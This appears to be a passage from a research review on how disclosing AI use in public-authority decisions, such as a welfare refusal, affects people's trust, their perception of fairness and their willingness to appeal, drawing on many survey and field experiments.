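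The disclosure also made the director's working practices seem less typical and the director seem less committed to the job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people first notice something unusual and then begin to wonder about effort and sincerity. They concede that they measured these reactions but did not vary them, so the experiment can't establish that order. If they are right, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary.

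In some settings, learning that AI was involved may not lower trust. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes two experiments with trust games, in which players can win or lose real money by relying on each other. Players who learned that a partner had written messages with AI mostly did not trust that partner less. One suggested reason is that people now expect others to use such tools. Results on AI in news and online text are mixed too. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a large UK survey experiment, found that labels made people think a text was less accurate but had limited other effects. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, concluded from a study of 40 readers that not every disclosure lowers trust.

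### From the workplace to the benefits office

Some of these findings probably apply to public authorities. A professor who grades essays and a director who dismisses a worker both have power over the people they judge, as a benefits official does. The experiments with investment funds also suggest that organisations, not only individuals, lose trust when they disclose that they used AI.

Participants seem to have suspected that people who used AI were avoiding work they ought to do themselves, and this worry applies particularly well to official decisions. In Ellery's case the suspicion would be accurate, because the official read two pages instead of 212. An official who uses a tool the department installed may not look lazy the way a manager using ChatGPT does, but an applicant could easily think the department is cutting corners.

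Other differences make the size of the effect hard to predict. Schilke and Reimann note that they studied trust in people whom the participants hardly knew. Most benefit claimants already have an opinion of the benefits office, and one sentence in a letter may not change it much. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust in government projects. Participants' existing trust in government and worries about privacy predicted that trust better. The experiment tested reassurance rather than disclosure, but it suggests that views about government are fairly stable.

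An applicant also has fewer options than an investor or a client. If Ellery loses trust in the benefits authority, she can't apply to another one. She also reads about the AI in her own refusal letter, while the warehouse participants read about someone else's bad news. Being refused might make her more suspicious of the software, or it might upset her so much that the line about AI makes no further difference. We can't tell which from these experiments.

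At least one disclosure experiment has involved a real public organisation. In *No Thanks, Dear AI!* (2023), a pre-registered field experiment with 2,000 people, the organisation approached job candidates itself. Candidates who learned that it had used AI were significantly less interested in its offer. This is good evidence that the effect also occurs in the public sector. But interest in a job isn't the same as trust, and a candidate can turn down an offer without losing much.

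### AI in tax, welfare and bail

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, come closer to official decisions, but with a comparison experiment. They pre-registered it, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. The 1,198 UK participants each read three descriptions of how a government might work, one each about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. Each description was of one of these systems, chosen at random:

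- human officials doing the work
- AI doing it, with an account of the benefits
- the same AI and benefits, plus one serious risk

The risk was that the state could no longer manage without the AI, that people couldn't effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could understand how it made them.

Participants trusted government more after reading about the benefits of AI than after reading about human officials (3.71 against 3.21), but they also felt a greater loss of control (4.50 against 4.14 on a seven-point scale). When the description also mentioned a risk, trust fell below its level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of participants who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

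The rise in trust may simply reflect a preference for faster service, so it does not show that an authority can disclose its use of AI without losing trust. The descriptions differed in much more than who did the work. Human welfare officials took four to six weeks and sometimes overlooked documents, while the AI approved many straightforward claims within a day. One of the two questions about trust even asked whether the government could make "quick and good decisions". A letter telling Ellery that AI summarised her records does not offer her faster service, so there is no reason to expect it to raise her trust.

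The result about control is harder to dismiss, because people felt less in control even though the service they read about had improved. An authority that advertises its AI as fast and accurate might therefore gain people's trust but still leave them feeling that nobody is answerable to them.

Other comparison experiments add little. In *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025) asked 2,100 people in Hungary about imaginary decisions in medicine, hiring, transport and financial investment, none of them official. Participants trusted decisions with human involvement more than AI-based ones, except in investment. This preference was weaker among people who understood AI well or worried less about privacy. *Balancing automation and discretion* (2026), which had people use a public-service kiosk, found no significant differences between AI and human arrangements, but with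 only 43 participants it could easily have missed one.

### Claimants and everyone else

Most people in a general survey will never receive a letter like Ellery's, so *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared people who receive welfare benefits with people who don't, in three studies with 3,249 participants in the US and the UK.

In the first study, 987 Americans compared public servants, who took eight weeks to handle a welfare application, with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more applications. They rated their preference for each combination of speed and error from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. The figure was 5 points in the UK study, where about half of the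 1,462 participants received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes.

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by 5.9 points out of 100 in the US and 5.7 in the UK. These gaps are small, but they appeared at every combination of speed and error. In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared nearly as much about accuracy as non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This is surprising because claimants are the ones who wait for the money. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants have other priorities that non-claimants don't recognise.

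The researchers also asked some participants to answer as they thought the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, even though the researchers paid those in the UK for accurate guesses. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by less than a point in the UK but were 4.8 points too low in the US.

An official who writes a disclosure but has never claimed a benefit may well expect claimants to be more relaxed about AI than they are. Testing the wording on a representative sample of the public wouldn't correct this, because only about a fifth of the US sample were claimants, so the average would mostly reflect other people's answers.

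The UK study also told some participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant against the AI's decision. Participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the research, says the information "slightly increased trust", which is more than the paper supports. Perhaps participants saw a right of appeal as a poor substitute for a correct decision, because a person whose claim the AI wrongly rejects goes without the money until the appeal succeeds. But participants were stating preferences about an imaginary system, so the result doesn't show that information about appeals is useless to someone who has just been refused.

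Everyone in these studies knew that AI was involved, so the studies don't show what effect disclosing it would have. They also didn't mainly measure trust. The UK participants were asked whether replacing public servants with the AI would change their trust in government, and the more they disliked a particular trade-off, the more trust they expected to lose. But they were predicting how they would feel about a policy, and people may react differently to a letter telling them that AI played a role in a decision.

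The only exposure experiment here suggests that information about AI can change people's views more than having an AI make decisions about them. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had either a human manager or an algorithm assign tasks to more than 1,500 US workers. Working for the algorithm affected the workers' job satisfaction and performance but not their views on AI in government. Factual information about AI did change those views. The stakes were low, however, since the worst the algorithm could do was give someone a less well-paid task. Losing a disability benefit to an algorithm could leave a much stronger impression.

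### When lower trust is the right response

Lower trust, treated so far as a drawback of disclosure, is sometimes warranted. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on someone else, whereas trustworthiness is whether the other party deserves it, which depends on their competence, good will and honesty. If people trust an authority less after learning that it uses an unreliable tool, disclosure has corrected their overestimate of its trustworthiness.

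Amsterdam piloted a program called Smart Check to score welfare applications for fraud risk. According to the Max Planck Society, it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. The city suspended it in 2025. Applicants who heard about the program would have been right to lose trust in the city's checks.

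The same reasoning applies to the baseline in a disclosure experiment. People who hear nothing about AI may trust the work more because they assume a human did all of it. If so, part of the trust that disclosure removes was based on a false belief. *From AI labels to trust*, a study of AI-generated videos, similarly argues that labels don't have to increase trust to be worthwhile, because transparency may "appropriately reduce confidence".

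This argument is correct, but it doesn't justify every loss of trust. An appropriate reaction depends on how good the system is. A label that only shows whether AI was used can't produce that reaction, because it is the same whether the authority checks every output or none. If a careful authority and a careless one lose the same amount of trust, the careful one loses too much or the careless one too little.

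There is also evidence that disclosure can do harm even when the AI is useful. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* describes a field experiment at a company that used AI to give employees feedback on their work. The feedback itself raised productivity, but telling employees that it came from AI lowered their productivity. This negative effect was smaller for employees who had been at the company longer. In the public recruitment experiment, too, candidates lost interest even though an exploratory analysis suggested that the AI could predict which candidates managers would consider a good fit.

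People seem to react more sensibly when they have something specific to react to. In the welfare studies by Dong and colleagues, support for the AI fell steadily as its rate of wrongful rejections rose. In the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, one description that lowered trust had officials signing whatever the AI proposed and AI handling the first review of any objection. It is reasonable to distrust such a system. A better test of a disclosure would be whether it lowers trust more for bad systems than for good ones. Neither team tested this with decision letters, and Dong and colleagues say they did not compare full with partial transparency.

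Both too little trust and too much can hurt applicants. Dong and colleagues warn that people who distrust a welfare system may not apply for benefits they need because they fear it will wrongly accuse them of fraud. But if Ellery trusts the process too much and assumes that the official read all 212 pages, she may conclude that her multiple sclerosis didn't count and accept the refusal. An authority is unlikely to notice this mistake, because people who wrongly accept a decision don't complain.

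An authority can't take steady trust as a sign that its disclosure works. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, argues that a register can keep trust stable on the surface without giving people the means to question a decision, and that this may erode trust over time. A survey taken soon after the register opened could miss that loss of trust.

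## Does a fuller account make a decision seem fairer?

Trust in an authority can build up or wear away over years, while perceived fairness concerns one decision or the procedure behind it. Someone can distrust the benefits office and still accept that it handled a particular claim properly. Perceived fairness matters to authorities in practice because research on procedural justice has repeatedly found that people are more willing to accept and obey a decision if they think the procedure was fair.

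An authority that now writes only "we used AI" could also say who did what (role-specific disclosure) or give better reasons for the result. Ruth Ellery's five letters all gave the same short reason, that her medical evidence showed no condition that would cause her fatigue. The experiments suggest that improving this reason would probably increase perceived fairness more than adding a line about the software.

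### Choosing between permit systems

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, used a conjoint experiment to study who does what. Participants see two options side by side, each described by the same list of features, and choose one. The researchers set the value of every feature at random. Over thousands of choices the other differences cancel out, so the researchers can measure how much a single feature, such as a right of appeal, changes the chance that people choose an option.

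In December 2019, 2,143 participants in the UK each compared five pairs of systems for deciding work visas and five pairs for residents' parking permits. For about half the participants, the parking permits depended on where the driver lived, which left officials little discretion. For the rest, permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, and officials had a lot of discretion.

In every system, an algorithm made 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision and an administrator processed the application. The table shows, in percentage points, how some of the features changed the chance that participants chose a system.

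| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Highest cost per application (£1,000 for visas, £100 for parking) instead of £10 | −20 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No details of the algorithm on request | −3 | −5 | −3 |

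Human involvement mattered much less than accuracy or cost, and its effect is clearly distinguishable from chance only for visas. Where officials had wide discretion over parking, participants seemed to like a 25% human share best, though the evidence is weak. Perhaps they suspected officials of favouritism, but the researchers did not investigate why.

Having humans make 75% of the decision raised participants' fairness ratings slightly for visa systems and had no measurable effect for parking systems. Accuracy affected the visa ratings about five times as much. Human involvement mostly didn't make up for other faults. Participants disliked an inaccurate system about as much when officials made most of the decision as when the algorithm made all of it.

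A statement about human involvement could matter more in a refusal letter than it did in this experiment. The participants could see each system's accuracy in a table, and no refusal letter contains that figure. Someone who doesn't know how often a system is wrong may take the presence of an official as a sign that errors get caught. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people hardly care who decides.

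"75% of the decision" also has no clear meaning. One could say the summarising tool made none of Ellery's decision, because an official made it, or nearly all of it, because the missing diagnosis settled the result. The percentages measure how much AI was involved but not what it did, so they are a poor guide to how people would react to "an AI tool summarised your medical records".

### An official who checks the output

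Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, described the division of work more concretely. They based their case on a system Amsterdam had proposed to detect illegal holiday rentals. After interviewing 21 people who rent out property, they ran an experiment with 223 participants. Some read that an AI system would assess a reported property and that a warning letter would follow from its output. Others read that a civil servant would evaluate the output and decide whether to send the letter.

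Participants rated the civil servant and the AI together as more able and more benevolent than the AI alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also rated the pair higher on integrity. People who rated the decision-maker higher on ability and integrity tended to think the whole process fairer. The researchers also varied the type of model and the source of the data (public records or cameras), but neither had a clear effect of its own.

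The interviews help explain why people value an official's involvement. One owner pointed out that databases can be out of date and that a house may have an old licence, so someone has to check. Eight of the 21 saw civil servants as able to correct the AI's errors, and six thought an AI system couldn't take account of context or let them argue their case. People like these would probably take "an official made the decision" to mean that someone looked for mistakes and would have listened. Ellery's official looked at one other document, so readers who take the sentence to mean more than that would credit the authority with a check that barely took place.

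Other studies of mixed procedures have produced conflicting results. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), cited in Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024), found that more human oversight can make automated public decisions seem fairer. But Yurrita and colleagues describe two experiments in which people rated mixed and fully automated procedures about equally. They also describe a study by Nagtegaal in which, for complex tasks, participants favoured a mixed arrangement only if they saw it side by side with a purely human one. This makes the results hard to apply to decision letters, because a recipient gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with.

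None of these studies kept the division of work the same and varied only how the authority described it. If ratings rose, participants may simply have preferred a procedure that involved an official. A direct test would put a binary label on some letters and a role-specific disclosure on others. Horvath and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of research, on the effects of varying what officials tell people about AI systems. Until someone does it, the claim that role-specific disclosure makes a decision seem fairer than a binary label is a guess.

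### Reasons in a refusal letter

The evidence on reasons is better, because researchers have kept the decision the same and varied the letter. Henning and Langenbach recruited 4,250 people in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender and education, and showed each of them three refusals: an asylum seeker's request to move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, where his sister lived; a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place within walking distance; and a business psychology graduate's application for a master's degree in psychology.

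Half the participants saw letters signed by an official. The others saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated and involved no human. Within each half, the researchers varied the reasons in five ways. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7. The table gives the average of the two ratings across all three cases.

| Reasons in the letter | Daycare example | Signed by an official | Fully automated | Gap |
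|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refusal only | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| Empty | We followed the applicable regulations | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Rule, and what would have changed the result | You could have had an offer from a centre further away | 3.98 | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| Rule, and the cause of the refusal | The centres you chose have no free place | 4.04 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

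The last two rows cover individualised reasons, which apply the rule to the person's own case. These reasons raised the rating of automated decisions by more than a point and that of signed decisions by about 0.8, so the gap between human and automated decisions shrank from more than half a point to about a fifth of a point. A fully automated refusal with individualised reasons also scored well above a signed refusal with none. It made little difference overall whether the letter explained the cause of the refusal or what would have changed it.

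The remaining gap was statistically significant only in the daycare case. In the university case, it had practically disappeared. In the asylum case, it was still about 0.2 points, which a larger experiment might well have detected. Good reasons made these refusals seem less unfair, but even the best letters scored only about 4, the middle of the scale.

The signed letters resemble letters from an authority that doesn't mention AI. They didn't say that no software was involved, and participants presumably assumed that the official had done the work. The first row of the table is therefore a rough estimate of how much perceived fairness an authority loses when it admits to full automation instead of leaving that impression. In the last row, most of the loss is gone. This should reassure authorities that fear disclosure, at least if they are willing to explain their refusals properly. But the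 experiment didn't include AI-assisted decisions like Ellery's, which lie somewhere between the two columns.

Henning and Langenbach note that the duty to give reasons in German law has an exception for automated decisions. If their results are right, the exception lets authorities leave out reasons in the cases where giving them would make the most difference.

The three cases involved simple questions, such as whether a centre had a free place. Ellery's official, by contrast, had to judge whether her conditions explained her fatigue. Henning and Langenbach say it is still unclear how such reasons would work for decisions that require discretion. Another limitation is that their participants read letters addressed to strangers.

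### When an explanation made no difference

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, got a very different result. They told 929 people in Germany that an AI system would share out work tasks, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places among them and 40 others. Participants entered their preferences for each. They then saw one of three screens:

- a blank one, with no explanation
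- a short list of the factors the AI took into account
- a technical account with a description of the algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of the group's preferences

They then learned from an official-looking notice whether they had got what they wanted. In fact, there was no AI or group, and the researchers had assigned the results at random.

Getting the preferred option had by far the strongest effect on perceived fairness, trust and acceptance, while the type of explanation had no overall effect. The researchers assessed the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect. They counted anything above 5 as conclusive evidence for an effect and anything below 0.2 as conclusive evidence against one. For explanations, the figure was 0.003 or less on every measure. The exact size of a Bayes factor depends on prior assumptions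 about how large an effect might be, but these values are still evidence against an overall effect, which is a stronger result than failing to find one.

The researchers had expected explanations to matter more to people who didn't get their choice, which would have been the most relevant finding for refusal letters. They found evidence against that too.

The difference is probably mainly due to what the explanations contained. Esch and colleagues point out that their explanations described how the AI made decisions, but not why it reached a particular result. Everyone saw the same list of factors, so a person who was refused a garden plot learned nothing about their own case. The closest equivalent to this list in the other experiment is the general rule, which had a much smaller effect than individualised reasons.

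But the general rule did have some effect, so this can't be the whole answer. Participants in the allocation study had entered most of the listed factors themselves a few minutes earlier, which may have made the list seem obvious. They also read the explanation before they knew the result, whereas in the German refusal letters the reasons came right after the decision.

If this reading is correct, authorities shouldn't expect role-specific disclosure or system documentation to make a decision seem much fairer, since both are accounts of how a system works. They may be worth providing for other reasons, but the line about Ellery's own medical conditions is the part of her letter most likely to affect how fair the refusal seems.

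### The influence of the result

Researchers use the term "outcome favourability" for the effect of getting what one wanted. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment that measured this effect. The researchers told participants that an algorithm had assessed them, but assigned passes and fails at random. Those who failed rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed. Telling participants that the algorithm's error rates were very biased had a smaller effect.

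Individualised reasons added roughly one point to ratings of automated decisions in the German study. The two experiments involved different people and decisions, so they can only be compared loosely, but the comparison suggests that good reasons can offset a fair part of the disappointment.

Outcome favourability also makes fairness surveys easy to misread. Suppose a benefits office introduces a new letter in the same month that it starts approving more claims. Its average fairness score can rise even if the new letter is worse. To judge the letter, the office has to compare refused claimants who got the new letter with refused claimants who got the old one. It should also check that the two groups had similar claims.

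Many researchers avoid the problem by asking about a fictional applicant, whose refusal does not affect the participant. This makes the effect of a letter easier to see, but participants know only what the researchers tell them about the case.

### Explanations, oversight and a way to object

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) describes such an applicant, Kim, who was refused a bank loan. A bank isn't a public authority, but the experiment is unusual in separating three things that official letters tend to combine. Some of the 267 participants saw an explanation of how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result. Some learned that an employee reviewed cases in which the system had low confidence. Some learned that Kim could contest the refusal, by objecting and supplying more information or by asking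 a new human reviewer for a new decision.

The researchers measured two kinds of perceived fairness. Informational fairness is about whether the person received an adequate explanation. Procedural fairness is about the process, including whether it is consistent, unbiased and open to correction. Explanations improved perceived informational fairness, while a way to contest the decision improved perceived procedural fairness. Participants who rated either kind higher also tended to rate the decision as fairer overall. The researchers found no evidence that oversight by an employee improved perceived fairness. Whether Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday also didn't seem to matter.

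The finding that oversight had no effect seems to contradict the holiday-rental study, where involving a civil servant improved people's view of the decision-maker. But the civil servant in that study's Amsterdam scenario made every decision, while the bank employee saw only the cases where the system had low confidence. The employee would never have seen a mistake made with high confidence. Participants may have understood this, or they may have found the arrangement too remote to care about. "A human oversees the process" would be true of both arrangements, so it is too vague to use in a letter.

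A further analysis of the loan experiment suggested that human oversight may have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. This fits the parking results, where people didn't want officials with wide discretion to make most of the decision. Some people evidently think human involvement makes decisions more arbitrary, though authorities often present it as a guarantee of fairness.

The right to contest has more consistent support. In the permit experiment, removing an appeal reduced a system's chance of being chosen by 9 to 12 points, more than twice the effect of human involvement in any of the three tasks. In the welfare study by Dong and colleagues, however, promising an appeal to a public servant had no significant effect on people's preferences. Participants in the loan experiment tended to give low ratings to Kim's chance to be heard and to influence the result, even when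 Kim could appeal. Each of Ellery's letters already has a paragraph explaining how to ask for a review or an appeal. If the loan findings carry over to benefits, that paragraph probably does more for procedural fairness than the sentence saying that an official made the decision.

Before the main experiment, the researchers asked 58 people to compare five styles of explanation for a refused home loan. The first listed the factors in order of importance, the second gave each factor a positive or negative number, and the third described a similar past case. The fourth showed what would have changed the result, and the fifth combined this with the numbers. Participants picked the two styles they thought would best help someone know what to use in contesting the decision, and named their overall favourite.

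The combination was the top choice both times. It was the overall favourite of 43%, while no other style got more than about 16%. On usefulness for contesting the decision, its lead was smaller, with 29% of the choices against 21% for the numbers alone. How much people liked an explanation therefore somewhat overstated how useful they thought it was. These were only opinions about usefulness, because the fictional refusal contained no error for anyone to find.

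When the researchers asked what participants would want to contest, 28 of the 58 mentioned the factors behind the decision or their weights, and 10 mentioned the use of AI. A label disclosing just whether AI was used would give only the second group something to object to.

### Can there be too much information?

Several of these researchers cite an experiment by Kizilcec (2016) on how much an algorithmic interface should reveal. According to Henning and Langenbach, it showed that explanations can reduce trust when they are too numerous, long or complicated. Esch and colleagues tested this idea, expecting ratings to be highest for the short list of factors and lower for both the blank screen and the technical account. They found no such pattern, and the neural network diagram neither raised nor lowered ratings overall.

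In the university case of the German refusal study, too much detail may have overloaded participants. The general rule in that letter was much longer than in the other two cases, with a grade limit and a reference to a section of the admission regulations. Among participants who saw signed letters, the rule scored lower than the empty statement that the university had followed the applicable regulations. The rule's length may explain this, but Henning and Langenbach say their design can't show whether it does.

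A long explanation can sometimes lower people's ratings, but the evidence doesn't establish a general length limit for an authority's letters. Kizilcec's result also concerned trust in an interface, and someone using a website can leave more easily than someone whose benefit is at stake. For Ellery, two extra pages would matter mainly if they made her miss the list of two conditions.

### A wrong decision can seem fair

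Choosing the letter with the highest fairness scores makes sense only if whatever makes a refusal seem fairer also makes the letter better for the person who receives it. The same experiments give reasons to doubt that it does.

Saying that the authority had followed the applicable regulations gave the applicant no information about her case, yet it raised the average rating by 0.4 points in signed letters and 0.3 in automated ones. In the signed university letters, this statement scored about as well as individualised reasons. But only the individualised reasons gave her something to check. They stated that she had 8 credits in biological psychology and needed 10, so she could compare that number with her transcript and object if the university had overlooked a course.

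The asylum case shows a milder version of the problem. The explanation that scored highest on average was that the applicant could have moved if his wife or child, rather than his sister, had lived in Hamburg. He could at least learn from this that sisters don't count under the rule, but he could hardly act on it. The explanation's lead over the other individualised one was also small enough to be due to chance.

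More seriously, none of these researchers tested whether people could tell a wrong refusal from a right one. Suppose that Ellery's authority replaced its vague statement with this:

> Your medical records list osteoarthritis of the knees and mild depression. Neither condition causes the severe fatigue you describe, so you do not meet rule 12.

This is an individualised reason of the kind that scored best. Survey participants would probably rate it as clearly fairer than the original, because it is specific and follows logically from the facts it gives. But Ellery knows, as they could not, that the records also contain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, so the same two sentences would probably make the refusal seem less fair to her. She would be right, and an improved letter should lower her rating in this case.

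Not every applicant is in her position. Someone who is very ill, or who never fully understood a diagnosis, might read the same letter and conclude that the authority had looked into everything. The objection here is that explanations can persuade people to accept decisions they have good grounds to challenge. This is plausible, given that empty reasons can work. But the evidence doesn't show how often it happens, because finding out would require testing how people respond to a wrong decision that is real or realistic.

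The conflict is greatest for the most candid part of case-level disclosure. In Ellery's level 3 letter, the authority tells her that the official "did not open the hospital letters". That line seems unlikely to raise perceived fairness in any survey, but it best helps her see what to send in and why the authority should look again. An authority that tested drafts and kept the one rated fairest would probably delete the line, and its letters would come to describe a more careful procedure than its officials follow.

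*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that researchers should study how explanations affect perceived fairness in relation to the right to contest, rather than treat explanations as ends in themselves. It also argues that people need to know why the authority developed and deployed the system, though this would help Ellery's adviser, or a court, more than Ellery herself. The point about contesting is right, and it changes what counts as a good result. If a letter helps people contest decisions, those who were correctly refused should find the refusal fairer than they would have without the explanation, and those who were wrongly refused should find it less fair. The average rating across both groups could stay the same even if the letter became far more useful.

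Perceived fairness still deserves some weight. A correct refusal that looks arbitrary can lead a person to spend months disputing it pointlessly, or to believe that the office never read their claim. Individualised reasons help prevent this and give the applicant facts to check, so an authority can often seem fair and be useful at the same time. Fairness ratings are a reasonable way to choose between two wordings that contain the same information, but a bad way to decide which information to leave out.

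## Does disclosure make people more likely to appeal?

People who think a refusal is unfair don't always appeal. It is hard to predict whether telling people that AI was involved would make them more likely to appeal, because there are reasonable arguments both ways. Someone who doubts that software can judge their case may take its involvement as a sign of error and appeal. But a person who sees software as neutral may be less suspicious of the refusal, or may see no point in arguing with a machine.

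The experiments slightly favour the first prediction, at least when people already know that the decision is wrong. But they measure only what people say they would do, and more appeals help people like Ruth Ellery only if the right people appeal.

### A wrongly refused unemployment claim

The most relevant experiment comes from RAND, a US research institute. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) gave two scenarios to 5,000 people chosen to represent the US population. For each scenario, they randomly assigned participants to a version with an AI or a human decision-maker.

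In one scenario, a state agency flagged an eligible person's application for unemployment benefit as potentially fraudulent and refused it. In the AI version, an algorithm that had learned from past fraud cases flagged the application, while in the human version, officials looking for the same suspicious patterns flagged it. Participants imagined that this had happened to them and rated how likely they were to take various steps. The table covers only participants who judged the process unfair.

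| Likely to | AI version | Human version |
|---|---|---|
| Complain or appeal | 87.2% | 79.8% |
| Join a class action | 61.1% | 55.8% |
| File a lawsuit | 43.4% | 41.0% |
| Take no action | 23.8% | 32.6% |

All the differences except the one for lawsuits are statistically significant. The columns add up to more than 100% because participants rated each step separately, and some said they were likely both to do nothing and to act.

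The gap of about 7 points for appeals is hard to interpret because the table leaves out everyone who thought the process was fair. They made up 30% of participants who read the AI version and 58.5% of those who read the human version. Counting everyone, about 61% of those who read the AI version both judged the process unfair and expected to complain or appeal, compared with about 33% for the human version, a gap of 28 points. The true gap is probably well below that, since a person can think the process was fair and still appeal against a wrong result. If 80% of the people who thought the process was fair would also have appealed, the gap would be only about 5 points.

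The order of the scenarios may also have exaggerated the effect. Everyone read about a job application first, and those who had read about a hiring algorithm were more likely to call the benefits algorithm unfair (74% versus 65%).

In the hiring scenario, a company rejected a well-qualified applicant, and AI made no significant difference to the share who expected to complain or appeal (48.5% against 46.0%). Perhaps AI makes people more willing to appeal mainly when they can already see a mistake. Companies reject good applicants for many legitimate reasons, whereas the benefit claimant was plainly entitled to the money. But a rejected job applicant may also have nobody to appeal to, so the comparison doesn't show whether this explanation is right.

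Participants' views of accuracy help explain the benefits result. About 72% of those who read the AI version agreed that the process might lead to too many incorrect decisions, compared with 56% of those who read the human version. Treyger and colleagues suggest that people accept some errors from human officials but treat an algorithm's mistake as evidence that the whole process is flawed.

There was little sign that AI made an appeal seem futile. When people thought the decision was unfair but said they would probably do nothing, the researchers asked them why. In the hiring scenario, 44% of those who read about AI said the odds of success were low, compared with 61% of those who read about humans. In the benefits scenario, fewer of those who read about AI said it was hard to work out who was to blame (15% compared with 27%), though this difference wasn't statistically significant. These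 groups were so small that the researchers left the answers out of their main findings.

Like the unemployment claimant, Ellery knows a fact that makes the refusal wrong. But this was a comparison experiment in which the algorithm seemed to decide alone, so it is better evidence about replacing officials with AI than about adding a disclosure to a letter.

### Less anger at a machine

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* provides evidence for the second prediction from eight studies of discrimination in hiring. In one, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told 770 people about a technology company that hired almost no women. Either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had systematically rated women lower. Participants' average outrage was 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. They also saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's ratings,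 which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage.

In another of the studies, 225 men said how far they agreed that the company was liable for intentional discrimination. Agreement averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had rated the applicants and 67 when a person had. Bigman and colleagues warn that discrimination could more easily go "unnoticed and unopposed" if an algorithm is responsible. If people react to public authorities in the same way, a label could make a discriminatory refusal look innocent.

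The effect was weaker when the researchers asked about the company rather than the discrimination. Before participants knew of any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a person (24 versus 11). After they learned of it, the scores were 65 and 60, and the difference was no longer significant.

The people in these studies were also onlookers. In an exploratory analysis of a UK sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but the reduction among women was only borderline. People who suffer the discrimination may be less forgiving of a machine, although the researchers say this needs further study.

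*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people do not hold public organisations less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. In its pre-registered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, participants did assign more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. An authority that names its supplier in a decision letter might therefore attract less blame for a bad refusal, even though the authority still made the decision.

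The two predictions may also apply to different kinds of mistake. People judge discrimination partly by its motive, and software doesn't seem to have one, so disclosure could make a discriminatory refusal harder to recognise. But a missing diagnosis is a mistake whatever anyone's motives were, and Ellery has no particular reason to think the official was prejudiced. Whether she appeals depends on whether she doubts the summary, and the RAND results suggest that people are quick to doubt software's accuracy. Disclosure therefore seems more likely to encourage than discourage appeals over factual errors like the one in her case.

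### From intention to appeal

The 87% is not a reliable forecast, because participants didn't have to find a form, meet a deadline or gather evidence while ill and short of money. Treyger and colleagues note that many people don't pursue a remedy even where the law is reasonably settled.

*Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of social media users whose content had been removed by platforms. The 230 who appealed had difficulties with the process, and another 245 didn't appeal. These numbers don't give an appeal rate, because they depend on who answered the survey. Some of those who didn't appeal didn't know how to, and others expected no reply. Disclosing that the platform used AI would not remove either obstacle.

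Researchers could also study behaviour by comparing platforms' complaint figures with the EU's database of their moderation decisions. The database records separately whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision, a difference that a yes-or-no label can't show. The comparison could show whether people contest one kind of automation more than the other. It would be only a rough guide for public authorities, since losing a post usually matters much less than losing a benefit.

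Whether people appeal may also depend on who they think will review the decision. People generally prefer a human to review an algorithm's decision. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (2023), Lyons, Miller and Velloso propose that people want control over the process to improve their chances, and that a human reviewer seems easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers.

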